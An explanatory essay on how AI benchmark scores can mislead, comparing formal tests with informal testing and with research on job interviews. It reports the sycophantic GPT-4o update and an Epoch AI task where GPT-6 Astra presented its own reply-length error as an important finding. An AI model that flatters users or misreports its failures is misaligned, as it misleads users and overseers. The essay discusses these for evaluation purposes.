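Results on long tasks also depend heavily on the software that connects the model to its surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI lists the 99.9% alongside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead on either figure, but a 37-point difference between set-ups would be enough to reverse many rankings.

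Test designers can make a benchmark somewhat better at separating strong models by removing the questions that all of them answer correctly. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis found that seven leading models had solved 30 of them on all five attempts, so it uses only the other 40 in its overall index.

### Knowledge and reasoning rank models differently

A model can lead in mathematics without leading in recall. GPT-6 Astra had the highest FrontierMath score in OpenAI's comparison, but no OpenAI model ranks in the top three for either accuracy or net score on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy. GPT-6 Astra also scored lowest of the four models with results on Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes problems that need specialist knowledge with problems that need reasoning.

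This comparison is rough because the FrontierMath gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is within the margin of error, the figures come from different testers, and the models had tools on Humanity's Last Exam but not on AA-Omniscience.

HLE-Diamond allows a cleaner comparison between knowledge and reasoning. It is a corrected set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which its creators divided into 500 that test knowledge and 500 that test reasoning. Artificial Analysis gives models the questions without tools and scores each half separately, so the same models face both kinds of question under the same conditions. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, much less than on FrontierMath Tier 4. Models that can't accept images may lose points because they still have to answer the 272 questions that include one. The reasoning half also tests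 some knowledge, because a model has to know what an expert's terms mean to reason about the question.

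## How benchmark scores can mislead

A higher benchmark score is evidence of greater capability only if scores depend mainly on capability. Scores also depend on whether a model has already seen the questions, how closely its training resembled the test, how testers word the questions and whether the answer key is right. Critics of benchmarks argue that these influences can raise one model's score above another's without making that model more useful.

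### Contamination

Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which can include benchmark questions. Most benchmark creators publish their questions, and copies spread to code repositories, research papers and forums where people discuss the answers. Even a new benchmark's questions may already be in the training data if its creators took them from an older one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from existing ones. They expect this contamination even when developers act in good faith. They also warn that a model can benefit from memorising part of an answer or closely related text, which a search for exact copies would miss.

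Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share s of the others right. Its score is

score = m + (1 − m)s

A model that has memorised 20% of a test and gets 60% of the remaining questions right scores 68%. If every model had memorised the same fifth of the test, the gaps between their scores would shrink by a fifth but their order would stay the same. The order can change when some models have memorised more than others. A weaker model that gets only 55% of unseen questions right but has memorised 30% of the test would score 68.5% and rank above the first model.

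Benchmark creators can make leaks easier to trace by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the files they publish. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file. But people who copy a question into a forum post rarely copy the string with it, so searching for the string misses most of these copies.

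A parallel test, made up of new questions of the same kind and difficulty, can detect contamination whatever its source. The first model above would score 68% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones. That 8-point drop is well outside the margin of error of about 4 points if each set has 1,000 questions, but with 100 in each, the margin is 13 points and the drop could be due to chance. According to Bean and colleagues, scores fell significantly on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years.

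New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, which complicates the comparison. Models know a lot about Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago, so Epoch AI's researchers also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't rule out that the model benefited from knowing the original. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and 95% at the sequel's. Their odds of winning are therefore about 3.4 times as high in the sequel, while GPT-6 Astra's were about 2.6 times as high. The model may have had a little help from knowing the original, but the human figures are too rough to establish that.

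Testers can also keep their questions secret from the start. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the AA-Omniscience questions private, and models scored almost the same on the public and private ones. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a programming benchmark that uses code licensed from private companies, so neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet.

Keeping a benchmark secret has drawbacks. Private code is hard to obtain, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, tried each task eight times and succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. That figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points if all the tasks are equally hard for the model, and by about 30 if the model always solves some and never solves the others. Outsiders also can't check a secret answer key for mistakes.

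### Training to the test

A model can be overprepared for a test without having seen any of its questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT, the American college admissions exam (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Training on similar material can teach a model which topics come up, how long an answer should be and which methods usually work. Learning these things raises the score on that test but may not help elsewhere. In the 2023 imitation study, for example, training on questions in the style of Natural Questions raised LLaMA's score on that benchmark, probably without teaching it many new facts.

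Bean and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no practice questions. Researchers try many training methods and keep the ones that score well on a popular benchmark, so over the years the surviving methods come to suit that particular benchmark. Luck also inflates the scores, as it does when a developer tests many variants on Arena and publishes only the best score.

Keeping questions hidden prevents a model from memorising answers, and replacing them regularly limits the damage when some leak. A program can also generate new versions of each problem. None of this stops developers from training models on the same type of question. Bean and colleagues cite tests that reuse questions from contests such as the AIME, which students sit without calculators. The contest's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so even if the questions are new, a high score doesn't predict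 how well a model will handle larger numbers.

A better check is to see whether the model also improves on a different test of the same ability. If its score on a mathematics contest rises by 20 points but its results on other mathematics don't change, the gain is mostly specific to the contest. Improvements often carry over at least partly, just as a student who practises algebra for an exam also learns algebra. The complaint that developers train to the test is therefore strongest when a model improves on a famous benchmark but not on lesser-known tests of the same ability.

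Commercial incentives favour famous benchmarks. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the method for doing so is much clearer than the method for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

### Multiple choice, wording and settings

Bean and colleagues found that 40% of benchmarks used multiple-choice questions for at least some of their tasks. A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest,

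score = k + (1 − k)/4

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer will get about a quarter of those questions right. A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing only 20%. Guessing makes weak models look better than they are and narrows the gaps between models, but it doesn't change their order. The conversion from score to knowledge is approximate, because a model that doesn't know an answer can often rule out one or two options.

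Models may also favour an option for reasons unrelated to the question, such as its position. A model that tends to guess A will score higher on a test where A is often right. Testers can remove this advantage by shuffling the options.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) investigated models' preference for popular answers, which shuffling the options can't remove. They took questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers for each question. They measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, then built several versions of each question with the same right answer and different wrong ones. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the famous Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

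The main study covered 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models had to choose a letter without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also tested some leading commercial models of the time. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions from one dataset, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model | Randomly chosen wrong options | Wrong options all more popular than the right one | "None of the above" is right |
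|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 6.5% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | – |

When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most popular options 66% of the time. If it had spread its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 46%, so it favored famous names. But its accuracy hardly changed, so popularity mainly affected which wrong answer it gave. Accuracy fell only slightly or rose for the other small models in the table. The researchers suggest that a famous name with no connection to the question may be easier to rule out.

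The commercial models lost between 5.6 and 7.4 points, probably more than chance would explain. Their ranking did not change, so a test with famous wrong options would have understated their accuracy but still shown which model was best.

"None of the above" had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B had been 10 points ahead of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but finished 65 points behind when that was the right option. Neither model's knowledge had changed, so the score must have depended mostly on how readily each model chose that option. A test that uses the phrase often could rank models by that tendency.

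A multiple-choice test can also miss knowledge that a model has. Abdallah and colleagues had five small models answer the MuSiQue questions without options. On the questions they got right, the models then picked the right option only 52% of the time when the wrong options were more popular. Popularity may not be the only cause, since choosing a letter immediately is a different task from writing out an answer.

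Scores also depend on the exact wording of the questions and the settings of the testing software. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Epoch AI compared four popular testing programs, which differed in their prompts and in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. The five leading models in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison were only 3.4 points apart on that test. Using the same program for every model removes most of the problem, but a difference of a few points between scores that different companies announce for their own models may come from the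 testing setup.

### Wrong answer keys

Stanford AI Lab divides flawed benchmark questions into those that are ambiguous, those with a wrong answer key, and those with a grading fault. For example, a grading program that accepts only "4" will mark "$4.00" as wrong.

If faults occur at random, they lower every model's score and narrow the gaps between models. Suppose a third of the answers in a key are wrong and models almost never match them. A model that would score 90% with a correct key would get 60%, and one that would score 80% would get 53%. FrontierMath fits this pattern. Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

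Errors in a test's answer key do more harm when scores are near the top of the scale. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that scores 97% may have made no real mistakes, and a model that scores 98% may only have matched more of the wrong answers.

Difficult benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answers in their keys because question writers often test their questions on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter. Suppose 3 of 100 proposed questions have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90% of the rest. The writers will keep all 3 faulty questions but only about 10 sound ones, so nearly a quarter of the finished test will be faulty. Having a second person answer each question independently, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA, can catch many of these errors, but this takes far longer when a question needs hours of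 expert work.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* proposes using models' results to find suspicious questions. When strong models tend to fail a question that weak ones pass, an expert should check it. This spares experts from reading thousands of questions, but if models have different specialities, the method may also flag sound questions.

Independent reviews are another safeguard. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

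### Construct validity

Even if a benchmark's questions are secret and its answer key has no errors, it may measure something other than the ability it is named for. In the broadest study of this problem, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was meant to measure, how its creators chose and scored the tasks, and what the creators concluded.

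Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. The ability combined several others in 61.2% of the benchmarks. At least 27% of the benchmarks used questions partly because they were easy to get, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

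These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The reviewers also varied in their judgements. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some of the most widely used. Still, it shows that users can't assume the creators of a "reasoning" benchmark have checked that it measures reasoning.

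Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. Solving its problems takes reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, so a model could fail because it is weak in any of the three. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but think anyone who uses it as evidence of logical reasoning in general should explain the connection. They recommend testing secondary skills separately. For example, if a model must answer in a strict format, testers should check whether it can produce that format when the question is easy.

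### One general ability or several

A benchmark's name would matter less if all benchmarks measured much the same thing. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor. If language models had one too, a good score in one subject would be evidence of capability in most others.

Kearns applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. This method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores vary together. In a standard analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the scores shared. This factor rose with model size (R² = 0.47), and Kearns concludes that it mostly reflected size.

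Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included size and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve. Instead of one dominant factor, this analysis found two of similar importance, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third that explained 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects and working out dates, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of many changes. The third appeared mainly in the largest language models.

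The single factor may have come largely from fitting straight lines to scores that level off at the top and bottom, rather than from leaving out model size. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). All three factors also rose with model size, so a model that does well on one kind of task will usually do well on others. The analysis used one benchmark and only multiple-choice questions, so these three factors are unlikely to be a complete list of what models can do.

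How general ability appears to be also depends on which models are compared. Thousands of models ranging from tiny to large differ mainly in overall strength, while a few leading models differ mainly in what they do best. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The overall index can distinguish a leading model from one several years older, but it is a poor guide for a programmer choosing between these two.

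### Scores and real work

Most people want models for work other than answering benchmark questions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because testers need to grade them quickly and often. Its main example is OpenAI's GDPval, for which hundreds of experts helped build realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, yet the economic effects of AI remained modest. Those modest effects are only indirect evidence against GDPval, since companies can be slow to adopt a tool that works.

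The Remote Labor Index compares models with people more directly, using real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human evaluators judge whether a model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Progress has been rapid, but a model that can match experts on one set of realistic tasks may still fall short of a paying client's expectations on most projects.

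In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and it had one attempt at each task without help. Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

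Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that every result would have needed revision or been rejected, and that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The test also became harder during development because the researchers dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try.

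Hong (2026) reported a new round in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models in the title lead the Epoch Capabilities Index with roughly equal scores, but human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

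The 17-point figure is uncertain because it rests on few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, the margin of error would be about 12 points if the gap between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, and about 18 if it varied by 30. The tasks also come from a single research organisation.

Another benchmark of professional work puts the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Both results may be right, because the two tests cover different kinds of work.

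Epoch AI's human graders found a difference that its index had missed. Their grading was a structured evaluation rather than a set of impressions from chats, because every model had the same tasks and the graders marked the finished work by hand against a fixed standard. Using people also mattered because the models tended to rate their own output above better human work, so an automated judge might have overlooked the same faults. Someone who had only chatted with GPT-6 Astra about its experiment would have heard about an interesting finding, and would have had to inspect the failed runs to discover that it was a mistake.

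## What informal testing catches and what structure adds

Trying a model on one's own work avoids several problems with benchmarks. Suppose a translator gives two models a contract she translated last month. This is the kind of task she needs done, so she doesn't have to work out whether a benchmark score would carry over to it. The contract is private, so developers are unlikely to have trained either model on it. She may also notice a fault that no benchmark tests for, such as making stern clauses sound polite.

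Informal testing can lose some of these advantages. Many testers reuse favourite prompts, and a riddle that thousands of people post online can end up in training data, just as a benchmark question can. Developers can also tune a model to testers' tastes without knowing their prompts, as the dispute over Arena votes showed. Testing on real work can also be structured, as Hong's study of Epoch AI's own tasks showed.

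### How people test models informally

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about how they judge models. Of these, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging replies, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well the reply fitted their work.

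The respondents were volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, and only 6% were non-technical, so they probably test models more than most people do. The 86% figure also doesn't show that benchmarks are usually wrong, because the question was whether this had ever happened. A regular tester could say yes after one surprise, and the tester's impression may have been the mistaken one.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose these for variety, so the collection can't show how common each testing habit is. The testers adapted their questions and standards to their own needs. One asked models to explain a concept to a non-technical audience through cooking, and judged the replies partly on how intuitive they were.

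Itzhak and colleagues automated the process to find out whether such choices affect which model wins. They took 100 problems from each of two sets of short programming exercises and wrote four user profiles, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem the way each user might ask it. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

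Other language models then compared pairs of replies from the user's point of view, reading each pair in both orders. If only one reply solved the problem, it won. Otherwise the models chose by the user's criteria, such as clarity or fit with the user's work. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on one of the two sets.

| Opponent and prompt | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
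|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, personalised | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, neutral rewording | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, personalised | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its answers at length, like a tutor. The judges therefore preferred GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner and GPT-5.1 for an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 did far better with beginners when the prompts described the user, while neutral rewording changed little.

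These results reflect presentation much more than capability. GPT-5.1 won only 1% of the original comparisons for the intermediate learner, so it alone can have been correct on at most about 1% of the problems. It won 91% for the advanced developer, so GPT-OSS-20B alone can have been correct on at most about 9%. Style must have decided nearly all the other comparisons. The experiment supports using informal testing to choose between models that can both do the job, but it doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong about which model could.

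Relying on model judges is a further weakness, especially because GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were both among the judges when they were compared with each other. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons from two other pairings of models. On the original prompts, they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time. Only eight of the comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was lower. Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive and accept that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own preferences.

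### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, informal testing caught a problem that OpenAI's formal tests had missed in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

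According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated tests before the release, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Experienced staff also did what the company calls a "vibe check", spending time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

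OpenAI released the update anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI also says it made the wrong decision.

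Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, while sycophancy is something a model tends to do. A model can solve as many equations as before while telling a user that a reckless business plan is brilliant, so the mathematics and coding scores may have been accurate. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the A/B test measured approval, which flattery can raise. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. It thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

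The case is only partly a success for informal judgement. The impressions of users in the A/B test were misleading. The expert testers did better, but some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they have doubts about most updates, their sense that a model is "slightly off" is very weak evidence of a problem.

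Even a weak warning can justify a few more days of testing when hundreds of millions of people will use the model. OpenAI now plans to let such warnings block a release even if the other results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Once testers find a fault by talking to a model, developers can use a structured test to check every later version for it.

### What research on job interviews suggests

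Employers have long faced a similar choice between impressions and tests. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. In a structured one, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by set criteria. Psychologists assess each method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of this research. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hire, which narrows the range of scores and makes a method look less valid than it is. Earlier reviews had corrected for this, but Sackett and colleagues argue that the corrections were often too large. The table compares their estimates with an influential set from 1998. It also includes the typical variation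 between settings, which they discuss in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation r can be turned into the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates will also do the job better:

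P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 64% for structured interviews and 56% for unstructured ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some researchers dispute the new corrections, but structured interviews score higher than unstructured ones in both sets of estimates.

Validity varies widely around these averages. In about one setting in ten, an unstructured interview would have a validity of about 0.4 or more, as good as the average structured interview, and in another one in ten it would have none. Performance is also usually measured by a supervisor's rating, which is itself partly an impression.

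Structure doesn't help much if the questions are about the wrong things. Knowledge tests written for a specific job had an average uncorrected validity of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for all knowledge tests, some of which had little to do with the job. A benchmark in the wrong subject may be a similarly poor guide for someone choosing a model.

### Interviews that made predictions worse

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether a poor interview can make predictions worse when the interviewer also has other information. Each of 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed another student for 20 minutes, then predicted that person's average grade for one semester. Most also made a prediction for someone they had not met. In both cases they knew the person's earlier grades and course schedule, and the researchers told them that earlier grades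 were the best statistical predictor.

The students' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one. Predicting that each person would repeat their earlier average would have given 0.65. Dana and colleagues call the interview's effect dilution, because irrelevant details from the interview led the students to make worse use of the earlier grades.

In a third of the interviews, the interviewee secretly chose the answers in the second half by a rule that ignored what the questions meant. If the first letters of a question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes, or the first option offered. Otherwise it was no, or the second option. The interviewers who got these answers rated the information as highly as the others did (3.3 out of 4, compared with 3.0 for truthful answers to the same kind of question). People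 can apparently form a convincing picture of someone from meaningless answers.

The harm did not recur in a second study, where 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with actual semester averages when they saw an interview and 0.26 when they did not. The first study also used only seven semester averages from five interviewees, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The overconfidence was more consistent. In the second study, students mistook 19 of the 32 random interviews for genuine ones. In a third, 57% of 169 students said they would rather have a random interview than none.

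Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews for selection but acknowledge one good argument for them. The psychologist Paul Meehl called a rare fact that overrides a usually reliable prediction a "broken leg". A formula may predict that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. An interviewer may pick up such a fact when a fixed list of questions would miss it, and sycophancy in GPT-4o was a fault of this kind. If missing such a fact would do serious harm, the interview could be worthwhile even if it makes ordinary predictions slightly worse.

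### How far the comparison with models goes

Someone who compares two models by chatting with them often makes the same mistakes as an interviewer. The conversations drift to different subjects, so the models face different tests. A confident reply is also easy to interpret favourably, just as the students made sense of random answers. Someone who already has good test results may give them too little weight after a pleasant chat.

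But a chat with a model can be much closer to the job than an interview is. A bricklayer in an interview only talks about bricklaying, while a model asked to draft a letter is doing a task that many users want done, so the chat is more like a work sample. A tester can also easily ask for the same letter twenty times, which an employer couldn't reasonably ask of a candidate.

Earlier grades predicted later grades partly because both measured the same kind of work at the same university. Few benchmarks are that close to what a particular user does, so a user with only a loosely related benchmark score has more reason to try the model than the students had to interview anyone.

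People may also be worse at judging models than at judging each other, because models fail less predictably, as Vafa and colleagues found.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Long experience with a tool doesn't guarantee an accurate impression of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They described each task and estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and then a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it.

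Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

Outside experts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues point out that such optimism was unsurprising given AI's impressive benchmark results. Benchmark scores and personal experience both wrongly suggested that AI saved time, and only timing the same kind of work with and without AI revealed the slowdown.

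The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

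A later pilot study got around this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program for fine-tuning models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

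AI probably does help people now, but they may still overestimate how much. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. But nobody measured the respondents' productivity, so the survey can't show how much people now overestimate AI's help.

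### A small structured test

A user can combine the strengths of both approaches by testing models on familiar work under rules set in advance. Suppose a chemistry teacher is choosing between two chat assistants to help prepare lessons.

1. **Write the questions and answers.** Before seeing any replies, she writes 40 questions, half asking for short facts and half needing calculations with several steps. For each she records the answer and what will count as correct. She tries them on a third model, so as not to put either candidate at a disadvantage, and replaces any that look too easy.
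2. **Add a few questions with no answer.** She might ask who discovered a reaction that she has made up. She scores these separately, since they reward only declining.
3. **Keep the conditions the same.** She asks each question in a new conversation, with memory off and the same access to web search for both models. She does this three times per question.
4. **Hide the names.** A colleague removes anything that identifies the models and shuffles the replies. The writing style may still give a model away, but a fixed answer key leaves less room for favouritism.
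5. **Mark the content first.** A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer loses a number of points that she has chosen beforehand. Only then does she judge clarity or tone. If she compares longer replies in pairs, each model's reply should come first half the time.

With 40 questions and three attempts at each, she has 120 replies per model. Here is an invented result.

| | Model A | Model B |
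|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 75 |
| Wrong | 30 | 9 |
| Declined | 12 | 36 |
| Average score if a wrong answer loses 1 point | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average score if a wrong answer loses 3 points | −0.10 | 0.40 |

To find out whether B's lead could be chance, she averages each model's three scores on each question and subtracts A's average from B's. This gives 40 differences. If s is their standard deviation and n is the number of questions,

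margin of error = 1.96 × s/√n

She uses 40 for n, not 120, because repeats don't count as new questions. If wrong answers lose 1 point and s is 0.6, the margin is 0.19, so B's lead of 0.15 could easily be chance. With 100 questions and the same spread, the margin would fall to 0.12.

If wrong answers lose 3 points, B's lead grows to 0.50. The differences also vary more, so s might be 1.3, which gives a margin of 0.40, smaller than B's lead. The heavier penalty is reasonable if pupils will see the answers before she has checked them, but she has to choose it before marking. Otherwise she could pick whichever penalty favours the model she already likes.

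She should also spend time using both models and write down anything that seems odd. If one of them seems too quick to praise her ideas, she can test that suspicion. She writes ten lesson plans, each with a serious mistake, and gives each plan to the model twice in separate conversations, once as her own work and once as a stranger's. If the model points out the mistake in nine plans when they are presented as a stranger's but in only three when they are presented as hers, she has good evidence that it is flattering her.
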